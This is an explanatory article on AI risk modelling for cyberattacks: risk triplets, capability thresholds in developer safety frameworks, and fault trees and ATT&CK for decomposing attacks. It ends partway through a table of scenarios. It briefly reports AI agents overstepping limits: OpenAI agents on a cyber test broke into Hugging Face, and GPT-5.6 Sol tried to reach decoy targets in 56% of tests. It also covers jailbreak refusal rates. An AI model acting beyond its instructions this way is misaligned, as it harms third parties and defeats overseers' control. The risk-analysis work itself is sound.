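# Risk scenarios for AI: from capability thresholds to cyberattacks, economic losses and other harms

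## What a risk scenario is

A risk scenario describes a sequence of events that leads from a source of danger to a specified harm. Engineers, insurers and military planners write risk scenarios to think about accidents and attacks that are rare or have never happened. AI developers, researchers and regulators now write them for AI systems too, and cyberattacks are among the dangers they have described in most detail.

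Suppose a criminal group targets a wholesaler with forty employees. With help from an AI model, the group finds a weakness in the firm's online ordering page, gets into its network, copies the customer records and encrypts the files. It then demands one payment for the key that unlocks the files and another for a promise not to publish the records. The firm refuses to pay, discovers that its backups are incomplete and rebuilds its systems by hand. It cannot take orders for three weeks.

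The wholesaler is invented, but the type of attack is common. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models it in detail, along with eight other attacks; the largest group among its authors comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. A real attack in September 2026 closely resembles it. Criminals broke into the network of a group of UK schools and encrypted 37 machines with ransomware, software that locks files so that the attackers can charge for the key. Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, calls it the first case his security firm, Bitdefender, has investigated in which a person and an AI model shared the work. The evidence for the AI model is indirect. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (2026), the investigators inferred it from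 timing. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attackers had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command.

A hazard is the source of a risk, and it can exist without hurting anyone. In the wholesaler's case, the hazard is the AI model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, give the ocean as an example of a hazard. Crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one on a liner, because the risk also depends on safeguards. The wholesaler's most important safeguard was its backups.

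The harm is the damage that results, counted in money, deaths or another stated unit. Here it is three weeks of lost sales plus the cost of rebuilding, in dollars. The encryption is only a step toward that harm, since a firm with good backups could suffer the same encryption and reopen the next day. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) therefore ask scenario writers to identify the hazard, the conditions that must be in place, the events in causal order and the final harm, and to mark the points where a barrier could hold or fail.

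The criminal group is the threat actor, the person or group that would carry out an attack. Analysts classify threat actors by skill and resources. Murray and colleagues use a five-level scale, from OC1 (attempts by hobbyists) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). They place the attack on a small firm at OC3.

Criminals were attacking small firms with ransomware before they had AI models to help them, so the wholesaler's loss is not all due to the AI model. Baseline risk is the risk in a scenario when the people involved get no significant help from AI. They may still have access to AI, and Murray and colleagues allow the criminals in their baseline a model that is too weak to solve even the easiest of the study's test tasks. They take most of their baseline figures from the two or three years before criminals widely used AI. Newer figures would be less suitable.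 *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (CBS News, 2026) describes a 2026 survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals by the security firm Semperis, in which 84% of the ransomware victims said that their attackers had used AI. Victims often cannot know this, and the true share could be much lower, but loss statistics from 2026 probably still mix attacks with and without AI in proportions that nobody has measured.

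Uplift is the change that AI makes to a scenario's parameters or total risk, relative to the baseline. An AI model might let the group attack more firms in a month, succeed more often, or move on from wholesalers to larger companies with better defences. Murray and colleagues call these volume, efficacy and target uplift. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the AI developer Anthropic on criminals and spies who used its model Claude, uses the word slightly differently, to mean how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it. The investigators look for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. In one breach of a software company, the intruders went from first access to bulk theft within hours. That speed alone does not show how much AI helped, because the investigators could not watch the same intruders do the same job without it.

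### Three questions about risk

"Risk" has been harder to define than "uplift". In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) recalled that the newly founded Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define the word. After four years, the committee gave up and advised each author to choose a definition and explain it.

Kaplan and his colleague John Garrick had already proposed one. In their view, anyone who asks what the risk is wants the answers to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each set of answers forms a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk *R* is the whole set of these triplets:

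R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

For the wholesaler the set might contain three scenarios, which must not overlap. The figures are invented.

| What can happen in a year | Probability | Loss | Probability of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers encrypt the files, the backups work, and the firm closes for two days | 4% | $20,000 | 5.5% |
| Attackers encrypt the files, the backups fail, and the firm closes for three weeks | 1.4% | $300,000 | 1.5% |
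| Attackers encrypt the files, and the firm never reopens | 0.1% | $2 million | 0.1% |

The last column adds up the probabilities, starting from the bottom row. Plotting these totals against the losses gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. The curve shows the exceedance probability, which is the chance that losses in a given period are larger than a stated amount. This firm has a 1.5% chance of losing more than $100,000 in a year.

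Many people prefer a single number. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, gives the usual formula, which multiplies the probability of an event by its consequences. For the wholesaler, the three products add up to an expected loss of $7,000 a year. Kaplan and Garrick thought the formula misleading because it treats a rare disaster as equal to a frequent nuisance. A 10% chance of losing $100,000 and a 0.01% chance of losing $100 million both come to $10,000, but a firm with $1 million in the bank would survive only the first loss. The average also doesn't show how much each scenario contributes. The one-in-a-thousand closure accounts for $2,000 of the wholesaler's $7,000. When rare, very large events make up much of the expected loss, statisticians say the distribution of losses has a heavy tail.

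Kaplan later added the scenario in which everything goes as planned to the set, and he advised analysts to write it down first. For the wholesaler, this is an ordinary year of trading, and analysts can calculate lost sales in the other scenarios by comparing them with sales in that year.

The question about likelihood needs care because nobody can repeat the wholesaler's year a thousand times and count the attacks. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence. To put confidence on a scale, they imagine a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has that a blind draw will produce number 632 or lower. Ransomware analysts need both ideas. The share of small firms attacked each year is a frequency, and analysts can estimate it roughly from police and insurance records. They have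 no records of how far AI will raise that share next year. For such cases, Kaplan recommends drawing a probability curve over the possible values of the frequency to show how uncertain the analyst is about it.

An obvious objection to the definition is that no list of scenarios is complete. Critics raised it against the Reactor Safety Study, the US government's 1975 assessment of nuclear accidents, because they worried about accidents that nobody working on the study had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept the point and add a last category, "other", to the list. The analyst then has to give that category a probability, and can always cite as evidence that nothing in it has happened so far. They also observe that the list for any alternative to building reactors is incomplete too. Their reply works best for technology with a long operating record. If an AI model came out last month, the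 absence of surprises is weak evidence because they have had so little time to occur.

### Forecasts, threat models, safety cases and planning scenarios

A forecast is a claim about what will happen. Bitdefender's researchers made one when they wrote that they expected attacks like the one on the schools to become more common in 2027. After that year, anyone with good incident data can check whether they were right. A quiet year at the firm would not prove the wholesaler's scenario wrong, because the scenario is only a sequence of events that could happen, with a stated chance. But if thousands of similar wholesalers all had quiet years, the figure of 5.5% would be hard to defend.

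A threat model describes who could attack a system and how. Security teams use threat models to decide what to protect, so the models can often end at the break-in and leave out its likelihood and cost. Touzet and colleagues treat threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that deals with deliberate adversaries, but note that some authors also apply the term to accidents.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. An AI developer might claim that its model gives a mid-level criminal group no useful help in attacking small firms. It would split this claim into smaller ones, such as claims about finding flaws or writing attack code, and attach test results to each. Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases cannot replace scenarios, because the author of a safety case looks for the least evidence that would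 credibly support the claim and does not need to trace every path to harm. They also cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's warning that people trying to show that a system is safe tend to disregard signs that it is not.

The comparison is slightly too favourable to scenarios because it measures safety cases against a comprehensive set of scenarios, which Kaplan and Garrick admit nobody can write. A careful safety case also lists its "defeaters", the conditions under which the argument would fail, and a scenario can start from one of these. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods work well together. A developer can offer its risk scenarios as evidence for the claim that it has identified the main hazards.

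Business strategists use the word "scenario" in another sense, which the oil company Shell popularised from the 1970s. Shell's planners wrote several contrasting accounts of the future and asked managers how the company would fare in each. They left out probabilities so that managers would not prepare only for the most likely account. These planning scenarios don't have to end in a measurable loss. One might describe a 2030 in which insurers no longer cover small firms against ransomware, and another might describe a 2030 in which automated defences have made ransomware unprofitable.

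Some texts could pass for more than one of these things. One of the nine attacks listed by Murray and colleagues consists of an OC3 actor, a small enterprise with money or data worth stealing, and a method of attack, which is to enter through a public-facing application and then make the double demand for payment. On its own, this is a threat model, because it gives the attacker, the target and the means but no figures. The researchers turn it into a risk scenario by adding the number of such groups, the attempts each group makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. An account that ends when the attackers encrypt the files is therefore a threat model, while a risk scenario also covers the lost trade and has a place for the likelihood.

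### Where the practice comes from

Nuclear and aerospace engineers developed quantified scenario analysis because they had to assess accidents too rare to estimate from past records. They drew fault trees, which trace an accident back to the failures that could cause it, and event trees, which trace an initial failure forward to its possible outcomes. The looser, narrative form owes more to military planning. In the 1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, wrote out how a nuclear war might begin and unfold, and corporate planners such as Shell's later adapted the method. Insurers that cover cyberattacks use scenarios because one flaw in widely used software could bring claims from thousands of customers in the same week, and past claims are a poor guide to the total cost.

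AI developers also lack a long record of losses, and most of them began with capability, which is easier to measure. They set capability thresholds, stated levels of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires some action, and tested their models against them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that such thresholds concern only the source of the risk. They prefer risk thresholds, which are stated limits on the probability and size of harm, whatever capability causes it. Comparing an AI model with a risk threshold requires estimating a loss in dollars from a test score, and a scenario supplies the steps in between. The test score then serves as a risk indicator, a measurement that gives indirect evidence for the numbers in the scenario.

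The European Commission's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on the companies that sign it to model systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. There were already real cases to model. Anthropic (2025) reported that a criminal with only basic coding skills had sold ransomware made with AI, and in 2026 it described people working alone who each kept up attacks on several victims. Such reports confirm that individual steps in a scenario do occur, but they are a weak basis for estimating its probabilities, because a developer sees only the misuse it detects on its own service, and Anthropic chose its 2026 cases as the most notable it had found.

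## Capability thresholds and the steps between a capability and a harm

Most large AI developers decide how carefully to handle a new model by testing it against capability thresholds that they wrote themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes this as an if-then commitment, in which the developer introduces stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a stated level of ability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the published policies of twelve developers and lists capability thresholds first among their shared features. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these policies served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

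### What the thresholds state

OpenAI's levels come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company is rewriting the framework, but OpenAI was still applying the 2025 definitions in September 2026. Google's levels come from version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Anthropic's current text is version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July. Its CB-1 and CB-2 levels concern chemical and biological weapons. The table paraphrases CB-1 from *CB Threat Models*, an independent summary, and CB-2 from ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

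| Level | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Remove the obstacles that now limit the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on fairly well-defended systems, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that would be useful in a real attack |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | With tools but no human intervention, find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems; or, given only a general goal, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish |
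| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Take the place of world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new chemical or biological weapon |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
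| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Give people with low to medium resources enough uplift with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to cause additional expected harm at the same scale |

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code or method that uses it. A zero-day exploit depends on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. A hardened system is one that its owners have set up to resist attack.

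OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for a model called Astra. Its earlier models had all stayed below that level, according to Tarre's *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model.

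Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has probably crossed CB-1, according to the assessment that *CB Threat Models* reproduces. Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold in May 2026. The earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic called the new wording a clarification, and Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy updates page that it had revised the threshold to better match the danger it had in mind. Google makes a narrower promise about announcing such findings. It aims to inform the relevant governments if a model reaches one of Google's capability levels and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

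### From a crossed threshold to a likely harm

Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels. To set them, Google identifies the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm, and then the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one. A model below the level should be unable to contribute much to such harm, but the harm also requires things other than a capable model.

People often draw a stronger conclusion from the news that a model has crossed a threshold, namely that serious harm is now likely. That conclusion needs five more premises:

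1. The model's test results carry over to real, defended targets.
2. People who want to cause harm can get the capability.
3. Enough of them try.
4. Defenders do not offset the gain.
5. A successful attack does large damage.

Someone can find all five premises plausible and still doubt the conclusion. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

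### Whether test results carry over

The evidence that OpenAI published on Astra concerns real software. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model writes exploits for known flaws. OpenAI's researchers worried that the model had seen some of the answers during training, so they built another test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Chrome. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-day flaws in the process. OpenAI reports that in tests led by experts, Astra built an attack that began when a hardened browser opened a single file. The attack escaped the browser's sandbox, the sealed compartment in which web pages run, and executed commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

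But a browser is only one part of a company's defences. An intruder at the wholesaler would still have to find the customer records, reach the backups and evade anyone watching the network. Tests on single products do not cover these steps.

The abilities that developers measure in tests can carry over to real targets, and the best evidence is a break-in from the summer of 2026. OpenAI agents that were taking a cyber test called ExploitGym compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a working business that hosts AI models. Axios attributes the breach to an unreleased OpenAI model other than Astra. One success doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed, though, and a technology company may be easier or harder to attack than a hospital or a wholesaler.

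Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. In 2024, Anthropic found that some of its own evaluations had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step, though it thought the resulting risk was low. Google warns that other people may put far more effort into bringing out a model's abilities than its own testers do.

A model that scores well on separate tasks may still be unable to complete them in sequence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated 32-step network attack. A hypothetical model with an independent 95% chance of success at each step would complete the whole attack in 19% of its attempts (0.95³²). At 98% per step, it would complete the attack in 52% of attempts, and at 99%, in 72%. A small improvement in reliability at each step can therefore appear as a sudden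 jump in completed attacks.

The chance of being detected also compounds across steps. Suppose that at each step defenders have a 3% chance of noticing the intruder and shutting the attack down. The model that succeeds at 98% of steps now completes only 20% of its attacks instead of 52%. A model's completion rate on an unmonitored simulated network may therefore be a poor guide to how it would perform against a company with a competent security team. These figures also rest on the crude assumption that the outcome of each step is independent of the others. A model can retry a failed step, which helps it on an unmonitored network but gives defenders more chances to notice it on a monitored one. It may also get stuck at the same hard step every time, in which case its average success rate across steps is a poor predictor of how often it would finish.

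Even completing all 32 steps in the simulation would be evidence only of what the model can do to a network, not of whether someone would get hold of the model, decide to attack a firm with it and cause the firm to lose three weeks of trade.

### Access, attackers and defenders

OpenAI's published cyber scores for Astra describe a version that few people can use, with the access available through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work. OpenAI planned to open the most advanced functions to a small group of testers first. It also trained the model to refuse harmful requests and tested this with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in one set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A criminal who signs up for the ordinary service may therefore get very little of the capability that the tests measured.

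But a criminal can keep trying. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success 59% of the time. The real chance could be much lower, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company also runs separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. However, a criminal who stole a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, might be able to remove its safeguards. Another developer might also release a similar model with weaker protection. Google takes this into account when it judges its own releases, reasoning that a model adds little risk if the public already has an equally capable one with few safeguards.

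The number of people who would use the capability is harder to judge, and no test of a model can measure it. Ransomware groups made money before they had AI, so some may see no reason to change their methods. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the effects of AI on one type of attack, the experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. People who expect serious harm can reply that automation makes the number of criminals less important. OpenAI's High level covers models that remove the bottlenecks limiting the volume of attacks, and one group with an automated system could attack as many firms as dozens of groups did before.

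*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 document, expresses less concern about misuse of models that developers offer as an online service, because small-scale misuse will probably come first and a developer that notices it can withdraw the model. This argument is good when misuse takes the form of a slow rise in ordinary crime. It is weaker if the first serious user is a state that takes care to stay hidden, or if the model's weights have already leaked.

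Some harm may not require a malicious user. OpenAI treats unauthorised action by the model itself as a separate danger, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be solving test problems. In such cases, the risk depends on how often models overstep their instructions, which OpenAI tested by setting up decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI later cautioned that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

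Defenders can use the same models as attackers. OpenAI is reporting the two zero-day flaws that Astra found to the software's maintainers, and once they fix a flaw, attackers can no longer use it on computers that install the update. Google expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage if someone steals a model at its cyber level, and gives this as a reason for recommending only moderate security for such models. It is less hopeful about some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, against which defences are hard to build, so an assumption about defenders that is reasonable for cyberattacks may be wrong for pandemics.

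Timing is the main difficulty with relying on cyber defence. In August 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other signatories warned in an open letter that there is limited time to strengthen defences before AI makes sophisticated attacks possible (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, 2026). Some of these companies sell the tools that defenders would buy, so their warning calls for some caution, but the problem is real. A large software company may fix a flaw within days, but a wholesaler with forty employees may take months to install the fix.

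### How large the damage would be

The *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Most cyberattacks cause far less harm. The wholesaler's three-week closure cost $300,000, and it would take more than 600,000 such losses to reach $200 billion.

Attacks could cause losses that large through many smaller crimes or through a single attack on something many people depend on. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and most of the attacks in their study are variations on familiar crimes. If AI made such crimes much more common, the additional loss could be very large even without a major attack. For single attacks, OpenAI points to military and industrial systems as targets, and it considers attacks based on new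 flaws or methods the most serious because defenders cannot predict them.

A rise in the number of attacks should appear in police and insurance records as it happens, but those records might give no warning of a single catastrophic attack. What to look for therefore depends on which of these risks someone has in mind.

### The case for measuring capability

Supporters of capability thresholds argue that a developer can test its own model before release, but has no comparable access to criminal groups and cannot observe how the security of millions of firms will change over the next year. For this reason, one of OpenAI's five conditions for closely tracking a danger is that someone can measure it with tests that closely follow the potential for severe harm. Two other conditions are that there is a plausible causal path to the harm and that nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools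 of 2021. OpenAI also argues that developers may need strong safeguards against harms that have never occurred, for which no loss records exist.

Thresholds are also quick to apply. OpenAI's researchers received worrying results on Astra over a few days in August 2026, concluded one night that they could not rule out the Critical level and published this the next day. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites the finding as one of two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards during training. If the researchers had first had to estimate the annual damage from Astra, they would have needed figures on attackers, victims and defences, and people who disliked the answer could have disputed each figure.

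A threshold can also take the path to harm into account. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, advises its members to write detailed threat scenarios that include the attacker, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact, and to identify the stages at which an attacker most needs help. Developers can then set the threshold at the capability that would remove the attacker's main obstacle. Google says it chooses its levels in roughly this way. When this works, the developer has considered attackers and targets when setting the threshold and does not have to do so again for every new model.

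Measuring capability involves more judgement than this argument implies. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires exploits in "many" hardened systems without giving a number, and the published examples come mainly from browser software and one operating system. The company reached its conclusion by weighing these results alongside experts' opinions. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that such judgements were becoming harder to make with confidence and more subjective than it would like.

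Comparison between companies is harder still. Later in 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published values, because these come from the company's internal code.

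### What a threshold leaves out

The main objection to capability thresholds is that they don't specify the size of the harm. This is only partly true of OpenAI's thresholds, because the company puts figures on severe harm. But it doesn't attach a probability or a period to those figures, and its definition doesn't specify whether the damage must come from one event or could accumulate over many. A reader who learns that a model is classified as High therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI expects it to add $10 million or $10 billion to the world's losses in the next year.

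The same capability can lead to very different losses. Suppose that 100 criminal groups each attack 40 small firms a year, that 5% of the attacks succeed, and that each success costs the victim $300,000. The annual loss is $60 million. A new model that doubles the success rate raises the loss to $120 million. If the model also attracts another 100 groups, the loss rises to $240 million, and if better backups then halve the damage from each attack, it falls back to $120 million. The new model's test scores and its position relative to the threshold are the same in all three cases. Murray and colleagues also conclude that a developer that never measures the risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it, or show that they are sufficient.

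Harm can also increase before a model reaches a threshold. The commentary on OpenAI's framework calls the High level vague and points out that it requires automation. AI might make human hackers far more effective well before it automates their work, so losses could rise while the model stayed below the threshold. A scenario that counts attacks and damage would capture this change if reasonable figures were available.

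Google's wording avoids part of this problem because it refers to expected harm. To decide whether a model increases expected harm, Google's assessors need a view on attackers, targets and damage as well as a test score. A capability threshold was supposed to make such guesses unnecessary, but assessors still make them when they judge whether the model has crossed it, and outsiders have less chance to examine them there.

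Replacing thresholds with estimates of loss would not be simple either. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 specialists and found no agreement on the best way to model such risks. Engineers can usually list the ways a reactor or an aircraft might fail, but general-purpose AI has too many uses for a comparable list. The paper also notes that the European code of practice asks companies to use "state of the art" methods without defining them. A company can meet its own capability threshold test with a set of benchmarks and a panel of experts, but to estimate loss, it must choose particular attackers, victims and steps, and defend those choices.

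## How scenarios are chosen and broken into steps

Anyone estimating the losses from AI-assisted attacks must first decide which attacks to model and how finely to divide each one into steps. Touzet and colleagues review the methods safety engineers use for this, with AI in mind. Five of these methods produce different descriptions when applied to the attack on the wholesaler with forty employees.

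### Five ways to take an attack apart

In a fault tree for the wholesaler, the harm is the "top event", the three weeks in which the firm cannot take orders. The analyst asks what could bring it about, then asks the same question about each answer. AND joins conditions that are all necessary, and OR joins conditions when any one is enough. A small tree for the wholesaler has three branches:

- attackers encrypt the files, after getting in through a flaw in the ordering page OR with a stolen password; AND
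- the firm cannot restore the files, because its backups are incomplete OR the attackers have deleted them; AND
- the firm has no working key, because it refuses to pay OR the key it buys does not work.

A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is just enough to cause the top event. This tree has eight, because each combination takes one item from each branch. Fixing the ordering page removes four of them, and keeping complete backups where attackers cannot delete them removes all eight.

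The fault tree leaves out the theft of the customer records, which plays no part in the closure, but an event tree would include it. The event tree starts with the break-in through the ordering page, and the analyst asks at each later point whether a safeguard works. Does anyone notice the intruders before they copy the records? If not, do the backups work? If the backups fail, does the firm obtain a key? On one path, nobody notices the intruders and the backups work, so the firm reopens after two days but still faces the threat to publish its records. Because the event tree starts at the ordering page, it leaves out break-ins with a stolen password. Touzet and colleagues note that analysts often combine the two methods, using an event tree for the sequence and a fault tree to explain why each safeguard might fail.

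A bow-tie diagram puts both trees on one page, on either side of a critical event such as "the group gains control of the network", with causes on the left and consequences on the right. The analyst marks the barriers on the lines between them. Software updates and a second login check go on the left, and backups and a plan for taking orders by telephone go on the right. The diagram shows the same events as the trees but makes gaps in protection easy to see. The wholesaler might find that it has spent its whole security budget on the left side, or that it has no barrier between the theft of the records and their publication.

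In failure mode and effects analysis, the analyst takes one component of the equipment at a time and lists how it could fail, why, and with what effect. For example, the backup system might have skipped the orders database every night ever since someone renamed a folder. The fault tree shows only that the backups are incomplete, whereas this analysis identifies a specific fault that the firm can check for before an attack. An extended version, failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, ranks the failures by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Analysts commonly score each from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. If the skipped database scores 9, 4 and 8, the product is 288, so it ranks far above a failure that scores 5, 6 and 2, whose product is 60. The method suits accidents better than attacks because it considers failures one at a time, and an intruder can cause several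 on purpose.

System-theoretic process analysis examines who controls what, and with what information. The analyst draws the firm as a set of control loops, in which a controller gives instructions and receives feedback, and then looks for instructions that would be unsafe in some circumstances. Suppose the wholesaler's manager postpones an update to the ordering page until after the busy season. The contractor who knows that the flaw is serious reports to her only once a quarter. Every component is working as designed, and her decision is reasonable given what she knows, so a list of broken parts would not include the problem. Touzet and colleagues apply the method to an AI developer's safeguards. In their example, an automated filter approves a disguised request for dangerous biological instructions, and the human override comes too late. The same could happen with a disguised request for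 ransomware.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, doubt that such methods work for AI without changes. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators and transformers and combine their failure rates, but they cannot divide a modern AI model in this way. This is less of a problem in the wholesaler scenario, because the trees divide the attack into steps and treat the model as a tool that changes the probability of each one. The problem is greater when an AI system plans the attack itself, since it may find a path that the trees don't include.

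### The vocabularies of cyberattack

Security specialists have their own versions of these methods. An attack tree, which Bruce Schneier described in 1999, resembles a fault tree drawn from the attacker's point of view. The attacker's goal, such as "the wholesaler pays", is at the top, and the possible routes to it branch out below.

The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, is a single sequence of seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. Most of the stages cover the break-in. Finding the wholesaler's backups, copying its records and encrypting its files would all fall under the last stage.

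MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes a catalogue called ATT&CK that divides the later stages more finely. It lists tactics, which are things an attacker wants to achieve, and techniques, which are particular ways of achieving them. The version that Murray and colleagues used has 14 tactics.

| Tactic | What the group might do at the wholesaler |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Find the ordering page and identify its software |
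| Resource development | Rent servers and prepare the ransomware |
| Initial access | Get in through the flaw in the ordering page |
| Execution | Run its own code on the web server |
| Persistence | Create an account so that it can return later |
| Privilege escalation | Obtain administrator rights |
| Defense evasion | Switch off the antivirus software |
| Credential access | Copy stored passwords |
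| Discovery | Find the file server and the backups |
| Lateral movement | Move from the web server to the file server |
| Collection | Gather the customer records |
| Command and control | Send instructions from outside the network |
| Exfiltration | Copy the records to its own server |
| Impact | Encrypt the files |

Attackers may take these steps in a different order, repeat some of them and skip others.

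Murray and colleagues decided against attack trees for three reasons. They would have had to draw a tree for one network and treat it as typical of thousands, which would hide differences in how much AI helps attack different networks. Little data exists about attacks on specific network set-ups. Experts would also have had to estimate a probability for every branch and dependency between branches, which might be impossible, and a model with so many parameters and so little data could easily overfit to a few cases. The researchers preferred ATT&CK to the kill chain because its longer list can describe both a beginner's simple attack and a state's long campaign.

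The researchers then simplify the catalogue by assuming that each tactic in a scenario either succeeds or fails, and that the attack succeeds only if every tactic does. They leave out a tactic if they see no clear way for its failure to ruin the whole attack. They sometimes treat reconnaissance and resource development as certain to succeed, because a group that fails at either never launches its attack, and they account for those failures by lowering the number of attempts. They sometimes leave out defense evasion, or treat it as certain to succeed, because the probabilities for other tactics already include it. For each remaining tactic, experts give one probability that covers every use of it, although an intruder who has moved between machines once can often do so again by the same method.

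These simplifications greatly reduce the number of estimates, but they don't fully fit attacks that demand payment both to decrypt files and to keep stolen records private. A group that fails to copy the records can still encrypt the files and close the wholesaler for three weeks. If the model makes exfiltration a necessary step, it counts that attack as a failure. A group that finds the wholesaler has good backups can skip encryption and threaten to publish the records. An event tree has a branch for each of these cases. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues explain that they avoid steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path, so their scenarios are closer to chains than to trees.

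Jackson and colleagues, who include Murray, identify a more general weakness in such frameworks, which MITRE and others designed for human attackers whose behaviour is fairly stable. The frameworks do not cover AI systems that attack on their own, and they do not trace how a particular AI ability makes a particular attack possible. Murray and colleagues have to supply that connection separately, by asking experts how a more capable model would change the chance of success at each step.

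### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

Besides a vocabulary of steps, modellers need a way to choose which attacks to model. Murray and colleagues describe each candidate attack by its actor, target and vector (the type of attack). They also considered including the attacker's intent and the target's level of defence, but decided that the intent follows from the actor and vector, and the level of defence from the target.

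Murray and colleagues classify actors on the five-level scale from OC1 to OC5. RAND's researchers designed the scale to classify operations, so Murray and colleagues define an OC3 actor as one that carries out operations up to OC3. They take the targets from American and British government lists of critical infrastructure sectors, which they combine into four groups: organisations with money or valuable data, targets of espionage, infrastructure that depends on industrial control systems, and transport and emergency services. For vectors, they begin with a study of attempts to use AI in real attacks, whose categories include phishing (deceptive messages) and malware. Phishing is often only the first step of an attack, so they worked with cybersecurity experts to write fuller sequences.

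The methodology paper puts the number of possible combinations at 560. It doesn't show the calculation, but five actor levels, the 16 sectors on the American list and the study's seven types of attack give exactly that number. To reduce it, the researchers applied four rules:

- Favour attacks that have been common in the past, such as ransomware against companies.
- Remove unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.
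- Keep only attacks in which AI should give noticeable uplift, whether in efficacy, volume or targets.
- Remove scenarios that closely resemble others.

Nine scenarios remained.

| | Actor | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
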